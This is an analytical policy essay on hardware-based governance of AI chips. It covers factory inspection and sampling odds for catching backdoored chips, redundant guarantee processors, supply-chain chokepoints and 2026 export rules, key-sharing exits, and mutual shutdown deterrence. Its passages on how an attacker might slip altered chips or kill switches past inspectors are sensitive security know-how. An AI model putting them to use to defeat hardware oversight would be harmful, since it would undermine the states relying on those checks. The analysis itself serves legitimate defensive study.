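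They would address this by having rivals design the enclosure together from scratch and justify each choice to one another. Any choice that made sense only as a way for someone to get in would then stand out. For the guarantee processor's logic and software, they think reviewing an existing design such as OpenTitan or Caliptra may be enough, because these parts are easier to verify after the fact.

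Google reports that OpenTitan runs more than 40,000 tests every night, and Bryankel says outside firms use mathematical methods to check Caliptra's design. Those checks cover the design, so someone must also examine the finished chips. Fraunhofer AISEC, a German research institute, did this for OpenTitan together with the design teams. Its *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)* reports that tests on prototype and production chips, assuming a strong attacker, led to several measures to harden the design. Years of public review had evidently left some things to fix. The designers cooperated fully with the laboratory, but rival governments might not.

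### Inspectors in the chip factory

If nobody can read a chip's circuits from the outside, the alternative is to monitor its production. Aarne and Petrie propose that an international body supervise the factories that make guarantee processors, either alongside inspectors from the main states or in place of them. Cameras would run continuously, and each major bloc might always have one person on site. The factory would restrict access and check its staff for links to intelligence agencies.

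The supervisors could also lock some of the manufacturing equipment to the agreed design, so that the factory would need the international body's permission to make anything else on it. This would prevent the factory from secretly substituting another design, but it would also give the body some control over when a new generation of chips could go into production. If every bloc's representative had to agree, any one of them could delay it.

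Every guarantee processor would then go through automated tests at a facility run by someone other than the manufacturer. A random draw would decide which facility tested which chips, so a government that had corrupted one facility couldn't ensure that its altered chips went there. The chips would travel between sites in packaging that shows whether anyone has opened it.

Testers would examine a small random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000, much more closely. They would feed the devices many unusual inputs, try to break into them to see whether they disabled themselves, and image the circuits in detail to compare them with the design. Outside researchers could also obtain randomly chosen devices to attack.

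The buyers, too, would receive a random selection. Suppose a factory makes a million devices, a saboteur has altered 1,000 of them, and a Gulf state buys 5 per cent of the output. It would receive about 50 altered devices, regardless of where the saboteur wanted them to go. A smuggler who hoped to buy 1,000 devices with a secret way around the rules would have the same difficulty. Mixing batches of chips that carry different licence keys provides the same protection.

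To get a useful number of altered devices through, an attacker would have to corrupt the factory's equipment without the inspectors noticing, interfere with the random draw, control a testing facility and then escape the final sample. Aarne and Petrie conclude that even an imperfect version of this system would probably make production too hard a target, so attackers would tamper with devices later instead. That seems right for a single government acting against the others. The conclusion depends on the inspectors staying independent of one another, and a host government could still expel them.

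### What a sample of one in 1,000 would catch

Suppose testers examine each device with probability p, and an attacker has altered n of them. One altered device escapes examination with probability 1 − p. All n escape with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the testers examine at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 1/1,000 and n = 1,000, the probability of sampling at least one altered device is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Aarne and Petrie give the same figure, but in a footnote they mislabel the expression as the probability that none of the altered devices is sampled, which is actually about 37 per cent.

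If the attacker alters only 100 devices, the chance of catching at least one falls to 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5 per cent. To raise that chance to 95 per cent, the testers would have to examine about 3 per cent of all devices, or 30,000 out of every million instead of 1,000.

These figures assume that the testers recognise an altered device whenever they examine one. Aarne and Petrie suggest saving money by imaging only some of the sampled devices. If the testers image one in ten of those, and only imaging would reveal the alteration, the effective sampling rate drops to one in 10,000.

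| Altered devices | Chance of detection if testers can recognise any altered device they sample | Chance of detection if only imaging reveals the alteration and testers image a tenth of the sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |
| 100,000 | Almost certain | Over 99.9% |

Whether sampling is good enough depends on what the attacker wants. Stealing a powerful AI model might take only one compromised device, as Aarne and Petrie note, and sampling would almost never catch it. Secretly training a model at the largest scale takes roughly 100,000 chips, and sampling would almost certainly detect tampering with that many.

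A hidden kill switch is closer to the second case. A manufacturer that wanted to coerce a country would need to be able to stop a large share of the country's chips, since losing 100 chips in a data centre of 50,000 would only be a nuisance. Sampling therefore works best against the kind of backdoor that buyers in the Gulf and Europe have most reason to fear. But the testers have to know what to look for. If the switch is part of the approved design, every image will match that design, and if it is in the AI chip, testers who image only the guarantee processor will miss it.

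### Two processors that must agree

Rival blocs might not trust any single factory, however many inspectors it had. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could design and make its own guarantee processor to the same specification. Every device would contain both processors, all data would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed.

Suppose an American processor has a backdoor that allows a forbidden training run. The Chinese processor beside it would still block the run, the outputs would differ, and the device would lock. Each bloc could therefore rely on the device without trusting the other's processor. Both blocs would still need to trust the component that compares the outputs. Aarne and Petrie suggest protecting that component with several nested enclosures, each made by a different bloc.

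Redundancy protects much less well against a kill switch. Both processors must agree, so a bloc could stop the devices by making its own processor give a wrong answer at a chosen moment. In the terms used for shared keys, the blocking group has one member. The design takes away each bloc's power to let something through secretly, but it may give each bloc a way to stop every device. The blocs might find out afterwards whose processor had failed, though the bloc responsible could call it a fault.

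A third processor and a majority vote would solve this, because two processors could outvote one that gave a wrong answer. But any two suppliers acting together could still stop the devices or let forbidden work through. The third supplier would also have to be independent of the first two.

Cost is a smaller problem. In Aarne and Petrie's example, a second set of security components raises the overhead from 5 to 10 per cent, which they don't think would be fatal. On AI hardware worth $10 billion, that would add $500 million. A third set at the same price would bring the overhead to 15 per cent. As a rough guess, Aarne and Petrie expect developers to accept 1 or 2 per cent in ordinary circumstances, 5 per cent if regulations require it, and 20 per cent only with high-level support. At 10 to 15 per cent, a redundant design would therefore need strong government support.

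They also consider having each bloc make the enclosures for the other's chips. China would then have a strong incentive to make enclosures that American engineers couldn't open, and vice versa. But they reject having each bloc make the other's guarantee processors, because a deliberate flaw in the licensing mechanism could let one bloc restrict the other's chips.

Countries outside both blocs could trust a two-processor device if they trusted the blocs not to collude. That trust may be reasonable when the concern is backdoors for spying, but not when the blocs share an aim, such as limiting advanced AI elsewhere, because both processors would then enforce it. Most countries would be outside the blocs, but they would have little of the world's computing power. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the performance of the world's GPU clusters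 and China about 15 per cent.

An outside country could at least read the specification and ask for randomly chosen devices to test. A Brazilian laboratory that found a hidden timer could warn every other buyer, which might deter the blocs from adding one. But imaging an advanced chip in enough detail requires expensive equipment and rare skills, so smaller countries would probably have to share a laboratory.

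### How ready the technology is

Inspectors could start work long before any hardware like flexHEG exists. Ansari's survey, published in April 2026, rates physical inspection as deployable now, but puts flexHEG's verifiable claims in the category that still needs research and has no working prototype. It rates joint cryptographic control of training runs lower still, as "speculative". Designers of such joint control would have to settle how to manage the keys, who chooses the signatories and what happens when one of them doesn't respond.

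Ansari concludes that the mechanisms treaties most need are the least mature. He cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop chip-based controls, and that these would take another 4 years to spread widely enough. If the companies had begun when his survey appeared, the controls would be in place between late 2031 and 2034. He warns that by then the most advanced chipmaking might no longer be concentrated in so few companies, which would make it harder for governments to get everyone to adopt the controls.

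He also argues for a lower standard of security than "tamper-proof" implies. Nuclear inspectors can't physically prevent a state from misusing its own reactors, but they can make misuse likely to leave evidence. A chip that reliably showed signs of tampering would allow the same approach. That standard suits agreements that rely on verification. It helps less against a hidden kill switch, because evidence found after a country's chips have stopped working comes too late to save them.

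Since then, engineering has advanced mostly in roots of trust. The programme for CHIPS Alliance's October conference covers new verification tools for Caliptra 2.2 and includes a panel with Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft on managing racks of AI hardware. This work could supply parts for a guarantee processor, but its purpose is to secure commercial data centres. None of the sessions is about governments sharing control of a chip.

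IFP, an American think tank, has proposed a three-year public research programme costing about $30 million. The programme would openly build a prototype of flexHEG's main components, which industry would then develop into a finished product. The proposal's author also worked on the flexHEG reports and so may be optimistic about the schedule. The sum is small compared with the cost of AI data centres, and the proposal argues that companies are unlikely to build the technology themselves because the main benefit goes to the public.

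### What the chipmaker would lose and keep

With an open root of trust, a chipmaker can no longer keep the workings of its security circuits secret. It also loses some control over their supply because, according to Google, a customer can buy OpenTitan from a commercial partner or have it made independently. Joint supervision of the factory would make it very difficult to alter large numbers of guarantee processors without anyone noticing. Together, these measures would give a foreign buyer much better evidence that Nvidia's chips have no backdoor than the company's own assurance does.

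The chipmaker would still design the rest of the AI chip and decide whether to include the open part. It might also keep the signing key. The H100 accepts only signed firmware, so publishing that firmware would not let an owner install a version without a feature they disliked.

The companies behind an open project also keep control of its official version. Anyone may copy Caliptra's code or contribute to it, but according to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025), a committee of the four founding companies settles major technical issues by a three-quarters vote and decides who may use the Caliptra trademark. Any two of the four companies, all of which are American, can therefore block a change. A government that wanted Caliptra to recognise several national keys could add the feature to its own copy, but it would then have to persuade a company to put that copy into an AI chip and a factory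 to manufacture the chip.

Inspectors could not help with that last step. They can reject altered chips, but they cannot force a factory to supply unaltered ones to a country if the factory's owner, or the owner's government, has decided to refuse.

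## Control of fabrication and the power to withhold future chips

A key can stop or license only a chip that already exists. Suppose five states share the key to an operating licence, and one of them also controls the factory that makes the chips. The other four can outvote that state on every licence, but the state with the factory can still refuse to sell any of them the next generation of chips.

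### Who makes a leading AI chip

Nvidia designs its chips and hires a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, to manufacture them. Lithography machines at the foundry print the circuits on silicon by projecting patterns of light, and other machines add and etch layers of material. A packaging plant then joins the processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply it with data fast enough to keep it busy.

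| Stage | Main suppliers for leading AI chips | Home of the suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, followed by Google, AMD and others | United States |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands |
| Other chipmaking machines | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, Tokyo Electron | United States, Japan |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
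| Advanced packaging | TSMC and specialist contractors | Mainly Taiwan |

A finished chip needs every stage of the supply chain, much as a shared-key scheme can require every key holder to sign. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could each stop production by refusing to supply their part, though some refusals would take effect sooner than others. A foundry that couldn't buy new lithography machines could keep using its old ones until they needed parts, but a packaging plant without memory would soon have nothing to ship.

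In practice, the United States has more power than the other supplier states because it can restrict what they sell. Under its foreign direct product rules, it claims authority over many goods made abroad with American technology, and advanced foundries depend on American machines and software. A similar imbalance among key holders would give one state a say in how the others sign.

Companies also reserve future supply by contract. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that, as of late October, Nvidia had committed to buying $390 billion of supplies and manufacturing capacity, up from $119 billion six months earlier. The latest increase came mainly from multi-year agreements to buy memory. A government that wanted to commission its own AI chip, with its own choice of keys, would have to compete for the supply Nvidia had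 not reserved.

### Stopping sales to China without a key

Nvidia's sales to China in 2026 show that many parties can refuse a shipment. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) eased American restrictions on chips such as the H200, a powerful but older Nvidia product. The bureau had previously presumed it would refuse applications to export them to China, but now considered each one on its merits.

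The conditions gave American customers priority. According to the Federal Register, shipments of a product to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity shipped for use in the United States. Exporters also had to show that the sales would not divert foundry capacity from American customers. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, but chips bound for China first had to pass through the United States. The US government collected a 25 per cent tariff there and independent laboratories tested the chips, so officials could hold up a shipment at the border.

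Beijing also withheld permission for large-scale imports because it wanted to depend less on American technology, even though Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). That is more than the 572,000 AI processors that Huawei, China's main alternative to Nvidia, shipped in the country in the first half of the year.

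Nvidia then stopped the shipments itself. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, announced the decision on 17 November without giving a reason. In the previous quarter, the company had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family, about 2 per cent of its revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. The Daily Upside's *China Market Fallout Overshadows Nvidia’s Blockbuster Sales Growth* reported in May, when H200 sales in China were still zero, that the country had once provided up to 20 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue.

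These sales are near zero again, though they may not stay there. In its August results, Nvidia assumed no data-centre computing revenue from China for the next quarter, but sales that quarter reached the $2.4 billion mentioned above. It made the same assumption in November.

The H200s already in Chinese data centres kept working. A threshold signature on their operating licences could have protected them from an American shutdown but would not have made Nvidia ship more of them.

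### The November 2026 export rules

The day before Kress's announcement, BIS released the rule "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", which took effect on 19 November. Chinese companies that couldn't legally buy the best chips had been renting them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips as a result.

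Under the new rule, an exporter needs an American licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that it knows will provide companies based in China or certain other countries with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure of computing power multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a calculation that the limit equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips. That is less than 1 per cent of a typical cluster for training a leading AI system. An operator can't avoid the limit by dividing the work among linked sites.

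The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts US-based companies that meet reporting requirements. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the United Arab Emirates needs licences, except for transactions involving only preapproved organisations. If the Emirates held one of five keys to its chips' operating licences, as in an earlier example, it would still need the US government's permission to buy more chips.

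A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that the US Secretary of Commerce can extend the list of countries without asking anyone abroad, after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. The public has until 19 January 2027 to comment, two months after the rule took effect. Under flexHEG with three approvers, a comparable change would have needed all three signatures.

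Chips already in data centres can also require new American authorisation if their owner starts renting them to Chinese companies above the limit, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Operators that were already doing so have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. BIS cannot switch off the chips of an operator that ignores the deadline, but it can restrict what that operator may buy in future.

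Nvidia has a similar policy. According to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*, the company has indicated that it won't sell to customers who rent more than half of their AI chips to Chinese companies. Either BIS or Nvidia could therefore cut off the supply of chips to a cloud company in Kuala Lumpur.

The rule's foundry provisions could matter most for shared keys. Foundries and packaging companies anywhere in the world now need an American licence to hand over certain advanced chips unless BIS recognises the designer as "approved" or "authorized". Holland & Knight note that Israeli companies, among others, can't qualify as authorized, so those BIS hasn't already approved face immediate disruption. Suppose an Israeli company designed an advanced AI chip that accepted operating licences from any of five states. If the rule covered that chip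 and BIS hadn't approved the company, TSMC would need an American licence to deliver it.

The rule might not survive a legal challenge in full. BIS had advised that its export regulations did not cover computing power provided as a service, and according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the new rule appears to expand the bureau's authority. BIS had also urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would explicitly grant that power. The House passed the bill in January, but the Senate had not by mid-November. BIS nevertheless maintains that its 2023 rules already prohibited some of these rentals, and wants companies that broke them to report themselves.

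### The Match Act and China's own chip factories

Without American chips, China would need its own, and Congress is trying to restrict sales of the machines that make them. The Match Act would ban sales to China of deep-ultraviolet immersion lithography machines, which are a generation older than ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines. The Chinese foundry SMIC uses the older machines for its most advanced production. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* reported in April that no Chinese company made an equivalent for volume manufacturing.

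The bill would also restrict spare parts, repairs and technical support for machines that certain Chinese companies already own. The April version named five, including SMIC and Huawei. American toolmakers already can't service advanced Chinese factories, but ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that the Netherlands and Japan still let ASML and Tokyo Electron do so. Lithography machines need regular maintenance, so a toolmaker could gradually shut down a factory by withdrawing its engineers, without needing a remote switch, which is the same kind of power Washington has over foreign F-35s.

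The MATCH Act, a US bill, would give allies 150 days to adopt matching restrictions before Washington extended its own rules to their companies. Up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), and the company expects about 20 per cent of its 2026 revenue to come from China. The Dutch government called the bill's reach over those sales unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). The Netherlands may therefore lose control over who can buy the most advanced lithography machines, even though ASML is their only maker.

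As of early December, the Match Act, the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act were all in the same defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a larger role in reviewing changes to chip-export rules, as The Standard explains. Eastland reported that all three measures had changed very little in the final negotiations.

At present a president can relax chip controls through the Commerce Department, as happened with the H200. ChinaTalk points out that no future administration could undo the Match Act's restrictions on its own. This could make it harder to agree on shared keys. An American president might want to offer China chipmaking machines in return for putting governed chips in its data centres, but Congress would have to change the law first.

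### How quickly a cut-off state falls behind

Suppose two states start with equal stocks of computing power, and every change to the rules on their chips needs both signatures. A supplier then cuts off the first state, which makes no chips of its own, while the second state's stock grows 2.5 times a year. After two years the second state has 2.5² = 6.25 times its original stock. The first state's share of their combined computing power has fallen from 50 per cent to

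1 ÷ (1 + 6.25) = 13.8 per cent.

The key's holder can still veto a new rule as easily as it could on the first day, but it has less than a sixth of its rival's computing power.

The growth rate of 2.5 times a year is an assumption that lies between two estimates. Petrie cites a doubling every ten months for Nvidia's chips, or about 2.3 times a year. Barnett and colleagues cite a tenfold increase in two years, or about 3.2 times a year.

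| Yearly growth of the supplied state's stock | Cut-off state's share after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 times | 30% | 16% | 8% |
| 2.5 times | 29% | 14% | 6% |
| 3.2 times | 24% | 9% | 3% |

Old chips also wear out. If a fifth of the first state's original stock went out of service each year, its share after two years at the middle rate would be about 9 per cent instead of 14.

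Domestic production changes the result far more. Huawei shipped about 1.9 times as many AI processors in China in the first half of 2026 as a year earlier. If the cut-off state's whole stock grew at that rate, its share after two years would be 37 per cent. That figure is probably too high for China. A stock grows as fast as yearly shipments only if shipments have been growing at that rate for some time, and processor counts don't measure how powerful each chip is.

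A partial refusal has a similar effect. Suppose the first state could buy half as many chips each year as its rival, a limit loosely based on the January rule for the H200. It would also have about 37 per cent after two years. This assumes it could buy the same models as its rival, but the H200 was already two generations old when Nvidia stopped shipping it.

Having less computing power does not necessarily make a state's AI proportionally less capable. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips are no longer a permanent chokepoint, because smugglers evade the controls and developers find more efficient methods. The Chinese company DeepSeek built highly competitive models at much lower cost than its American rivals. This is good evidence that a state with 14 per cent of the computing power could have much more than 14 per cent of the capability.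 But a rival state with six times as much hardware can also use any method that DeepSeek publishes. Chatham House also accepts that the controls have limited Chinese companies' computing power.

A growing gap might eventually affect the keys too. One version of the flexHEG proposal suggests allocating votes on the rules based on each state's importance in AI. Under that system, the cut-off state could expect demands to give up some of its votes.

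### What refusing costs the supplier

A company that can sell everything it makes loses little by refusing a customer. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the November rule might reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44–62 billion next year. Kress replied that the rule would not affect total revenue, because other customers were waiting for the same chips (The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports both claims). She had an interest in reassuring investors, but Nvidia's forecast of $130 billion for the current quarter, up from $115.8 billion, supports her claim for now. If demand for AI chips fell, turning customers away would cost Nvidia much more, and its large commitments to suppliers would add to the pressure to sell.

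The supplier also risks losing the customer for good. China used to depend heavily on Nvidia, but after four years of changing American restrictions, its government left 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong rather than let them in, even though Chinese companies were short of computing power. Threatening to withhold H200s from China therefore achieves very little. The government presumably expects that buying Huawei's processors now will pay for better ones later.

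This doesn't mean refusal has failed. Chinese companies were still renting large numbers of American chips in Southeast Asia, which they would have had less reason to do if they could get enough good ones at home. Refusal may slow China down for several years and still lead it to build an industry that makes later refusals useless. That tradeoff could make sense for Washington if it expects AI to transform military power by 2030, but much less so if it expects a rivalry that lasts for decades.

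China can also withhold supplies. It dominates the refining of several metals that electronics and weapons makers need, and it restricted exports of gallium and germanium in 2023 and of some rare-earth metals in 2025. After the November rule, its commerce ministry promised unspecified countermeasures. Such retaliation could hurt an American carmaker more than Nvidia, so the people who decide to withhold chips may not be the ones harmed. Smaller buyers such as Malaysia have no comparable material to withhold, so the threat of retaliation protects them much less.

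### Leaving a key-sharing agreement gradually

A state that can make its own chips can also make them without the locks. Suppose it has signed a key-sharing agreement and owns a million governed chips, of which 200,000 wear out each year. It replaces them with 300,000 ungoverned chips a year from its own factories, all equally powerful. After one year, ungoverned chips are 27 per cent of its stock. After two years it has 600,000 of each kind, and after five years all 1.5 million of its chips are ungoverned.

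The state never has to veto a rule, break open an enclosure or announce that it is leaving, so other signatories would find it hard to tell when to respond. Their power to stop its chips would shrink every year, while its own signature would still count as much as before. If the agreement let any one party stop everyone's chips, the state could eventually lock its partners' data centres and leave most of its own running.

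The agreement could ban the production of ungoverned AI chips and send inspectors into the factories. Inspectors could report a breach, but someone would still have to impose a penalty. The most effective penalty would be to cut off the offending state's supply of machines and parts, as the Match Act would do to Chinese factories for other reasons. This makes it hard to both share keys and break up the supply chain, because the concentration that lets a few governments coerce buyers also lets them punish a state that makes ungoverned chips. If every large country could build its own lithography machines, no supplier could coerce them, but a key-sharing agreement would be voluntary for all of them.

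China hasn't reached that point, since SMIC still relies on foreign machines. But Ansari warns that chipmaking may be less concentrated by the time chip-based controls are ready. If so, the agreement might be easiest to enforce before the hardware it requires is available.

### Supply guarantees and stockpiles

A supplying state's promise to keep selling chips would be hard to enforce. Suppose the United States guaranteed the United Arab Emirates 200,000 of Nvidia's newest chips every year for five years. The Emirates could sue Nvidia for breaking its contract, but commercial contracts commonly excuse a seller whose own government forbids the sale. No court could make the United States issue the export licences, even if withholding them broke a treaty.

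Recent American policy is not encouraging for buyers. BIS relaxed its rules on the H200 in January 2026 and tightened the rules for much of Southeast Asia in November. WilmerHale notes that shipments in transit when the November rule was published stayed under the old rules only if they arrived within 30 days. This exception did not cover orders that had not yet shipped.

Washington could make a guarantee more credible by depositing, say, $8 billion with a bank in a neutral country, to be paid to the Emirates if the chips didn't arrive. At an assumed $40,000 a chip, that would refund a full year's supply, and the bank could pay without American cooperation. But the Emirates would receive dollars when it needed chips, and Nvidia's rivals might have none to sell. An American government that thought withholding the chips was essential to national security would probably forfeit the deposit.

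A stockpile does not depend on anyone's promise, because the buyer already has the chips, but it is an expensive way to gain a little time. Suppose the cut-off state in the earlier calculation had bought twice as many chips and kept half in reserve. After two years it would have 24 per cent of the combined computing power instead of 14, but its share would fall to 14 per cent about nine months later, because its rival's stock doubles every nine months.

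Chips in storage also earn nothing and become obsolete. If they are governed chips, they still need operating licences when the state takes them out, so a reserve helps if a factory stops selling but not if key holders stop signing licences. A large reserve might even look like preparation for leaving the agreement. Storing spare parts for lithography machines could be better, at least for a state with factories, because they would let it keep making new chips.

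### Joint factories, Chips for Peace and a divided supply chain

Several states could own a chip factory together and divide its output, but their power to enforce that division would depend mainly on where the factory was. The host government controls the land, the power supply and the border, so it could keep all the chips in a crisis. A factory in Taiwan partly owned by Brazil would still have to obey Taiwanese law, and the November rule could require an American licence before the factory delivered certain chips to Brazil.

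The host would not have complete control either. The factory would need parts from ASML, machines from California and engineers who know how to run them. A host that seized the factory might get the chips already in production, but output might then fall as the machines broke down. This gives the foreign partners some protection if they include the countries that supply the machines. A partner that contributed only money couldn't enforce its claim on the output.

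Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, proposed a wider bargain in *Chips for Peace* (2024). He modelled it on Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology in return for safeguards. Member states would regulate their own most advanced AI, share its benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and work together, for example through export controls on chips, to stop non-members from undermining these commitments.

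The suppliers can enforce this bargain more easily than the buyers can. They can stop selling chips to a member that ignores the safety rules, but if they break their own promise to share benefits, the buyers can only complain or leave. Buyers that left would become non-members, to whom the suppliers may refuse chips. Membership would still give buyers a common forum and a written standard to appeal to. The bargain would protect them better if they could jointly withhold something the suppliers needed, such as metals, electricity for data centres or access to their markets.

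Aarne and Petrie suggest spreading the supply chain so that no bloc can produce chips alone. Enforcement would then come from the loss each bloc would suffer by refusing to cooperate. For example, the American bloc might be the only one able to fabricate advanced processors, and China the only one able to make the memory that goes with them. If Washington stopped sending processors to China, Beijing could stop sending memory to America, and neither would get new AI chips. For future production, this would be equivalent to a common operating licence that stops the chips of everyone who refuses to sign.

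Splitting fabrication between the blocs is the strongest of the remedies, because it doesn't depend on a court or on anyone's goodwill. It lasts only as long as neither bloc can replace the other's part of the process. If a new memory industry takes four years to build and the American bloc has a year's supply in storage, a break would leave it without new chips for three years. Each bloc would have good reason to enlarge its stockpile and secretly start building the stage it lacks, and to suspect the other of doing the same.

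A halt in production would also hurt the two blocs unequally, because freezing their existing stocks of chips favors whichever bloc is ahead. The United States is currently ahead by a wide margin and might gladly accept such a freeze.

To set up such a chain, the United States and its allies would have to let China make something they could not make themselves, and China would have to stop trying to make everything else. The Match Act and Beijing's restrictions on the H200 both go in the opposite direction. Smaller countries could gain from a divided chain only if they controlled a stage themselves or if the blocs competed to supply them. Chatham House recommends that like-minded states diversify their digital infrastructure together so that no single country controls every layer. For a group of middle powers, that might mean taking over a stage such as packaging, which they could threaten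 to withhold from the countries that design and fabricate the chips.

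## Mutual shutdown powers between states with unequal capabilities

A state that is falling behind in AI might gain more from the power to stop its rival's chips than from trying to match them. Aarne and Petrie suggest using operating licences to let each bloc of states disable much of the others' AI computing. With two blocs, each bloc's chips would keep running only while the other bloc renewed their licences.

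B's power over A's chips would not shrink as B fell further behind. In the supply cut-off calculation, the state without new chips had 14 per cent of the two states' combined computing power after two years. With a mutual shutdown power, it could still stop the other 86 per cent if those chips carried the lock.

Aarne and Petrie don't expect blocs to use this power regularly. They think it would give lagging states leverage to make the leaders slow down or share their technology. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes a possible bargain in which states get subsidised access to the best AI models in exchange for not developing their own. If B used the models on A's servers, A could later withdraw them. Aarne and Petrie suggest that A could instead put a copy on B's own flexHEG devices. B could then use it privately and permanently,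 but could not extract the model or remove its safeguards.

### The comparison with sabotage

Aarne and Petrie call the mutual veto a "less explosive" variant of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a form of deterrence named by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers won't attack each other because each could destroy the other in return. Under MAIM, a state that saw a rival making a bid for AI dominance would sabotage the project before it succeeded. It might secretly degrade a training run or, in an extreme case, bomb the data centre. The threat of sabotage should deter states from making such a bid.

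Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, because such a project is fairly easy to sabotage. To keep deterrence stable, they recommend that states build AI facilities far from cities, give one another some view into their data centres and say clearly how they would escalate.

Refusing a licence is much safer than bombing a building, because the chips can start again as soon as the refusing bloc signs, and A knows who stopped them. But sabotage doesn't require A's consent, as the lock does. It can also reach chips that don't carry a lock, and it can target a single dangerous project without stopping A's hospitals.

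Whether A should accept the lock therefore depends largely on what B could do without it. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right, the lock would replace a dangerous power that B already has with a safer one. But if A can defend its data centres, the lock would give B a new power, and A would want something substantial in return.

### Balance of power or sovereignty

A lead in AI may grow by itself, because better AI systems speed up the research that produces the next ones. Aarne and Petrie worry that a state afraid of being left behind for good might attack while it still can. They discuss two kinds of promise that could reassure it. One is a balance-of-power guarantee that no major state will get too far ahead of the others. The other is a sovereignty guarantee, which lets the leading state advance but includes a promise that its AI will not threaten other states' independence, in particular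 by making their nuclear weapons useless as a deterrent.

The mutual veto is one way to guarantee a balance of power. States could also cap the computation that goes into each model, but a state with more chips could still use them to find better algorithms. They could cap the total computing power in each other's data centres, which would require good tracking of chips but no locks. Or they could move all of the most advanced development into one international project. A cap requires states to agree on a fair balance beforehand. A veto lets them postpone that argument, but leaves A unsure how much B will eventually demand.

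A sovereignty guarantee is harder to check. It is much harder for states to ban inventions nobody has thought of yet than a technology they already understand, such as missile defence, which the United States and the Soviet Union restricted by treaty in 1972. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine AI systems that could locate submarines or mobile missile launchers, which a nuclear state relies on to survive a first strike. Aarne and Petrie think that verifying that a country is doing no such work might eventually mean monitoring its entire research system.

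Aarne and Petrie also consider a promise not to deploy powerful non-nuclear weapons that threaten others. States might prove to each other that an AI-controlled drone would refuse to take part in an attack. They count this among the most speculative ideas in their report, partly because a strike on an enemy's missile base can be defensive.

Leaders would strongly prefer to offer a sovereignty guarantee, since it lets them keep most of the economic benefits of being ahead. Laggards have good reason to hold out for a balance of power. If laggard B accepted leader A's promise and an unforeseen weapon became possible ten years later, B would by then be far poorer and technologically weaker than A, with little means of enforcing the promise. B's best chance to bargain is therefore early, while its army and economy still give it leverage.

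### What the veto is worth in a bargain

An invented example shows how much the veto might help B. Suppose running all the chips produces benefits worth 100 units a year, of which A gets 80 and B gets 20 without a veto. Now suppose each bloc can stop the other's chips, and that if either does, the other retaliates. After a shutdown, A would still have 30 units from ungoverned chips and older methods, and B would have 5.

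The two blocs together would have 35 units after a shutdown and 100 if they reached an agreement, so agreement is worth an extra 65. If they split that gain equally, each gets 32.5 on top of what it would have had anyway:

A: 30 + 32.5 = 62.5

B: 5 + 32.5 = 37.5

The veto nearly doubles B's share, but A still gets much more because it can better withstand a shutdown. A could give B the extra 17.5 units as money, chips or access to its models.

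If A would keep a units after a shutdown and B would keep b, B's share of the bargain is (100 − a + b) ÷ 2, which depends only on the difference between a and b.

| A keeps after a shutdown | B keeps after a shutdown | A's share of the bargain | B's share of the bargain | Change for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 52.5 | 47.5 | +27.5 |
| 30 | 5 | 62.5 | 37.5 | +17.5 |
| 30 | 15 | 57.5 | 42.5 | +22.5 |
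| 50 | 5 | 72.5 | 27.5 | +7.5 |
| 65 | 5 | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| 75 | 5 | 85 | 15 | −5 |

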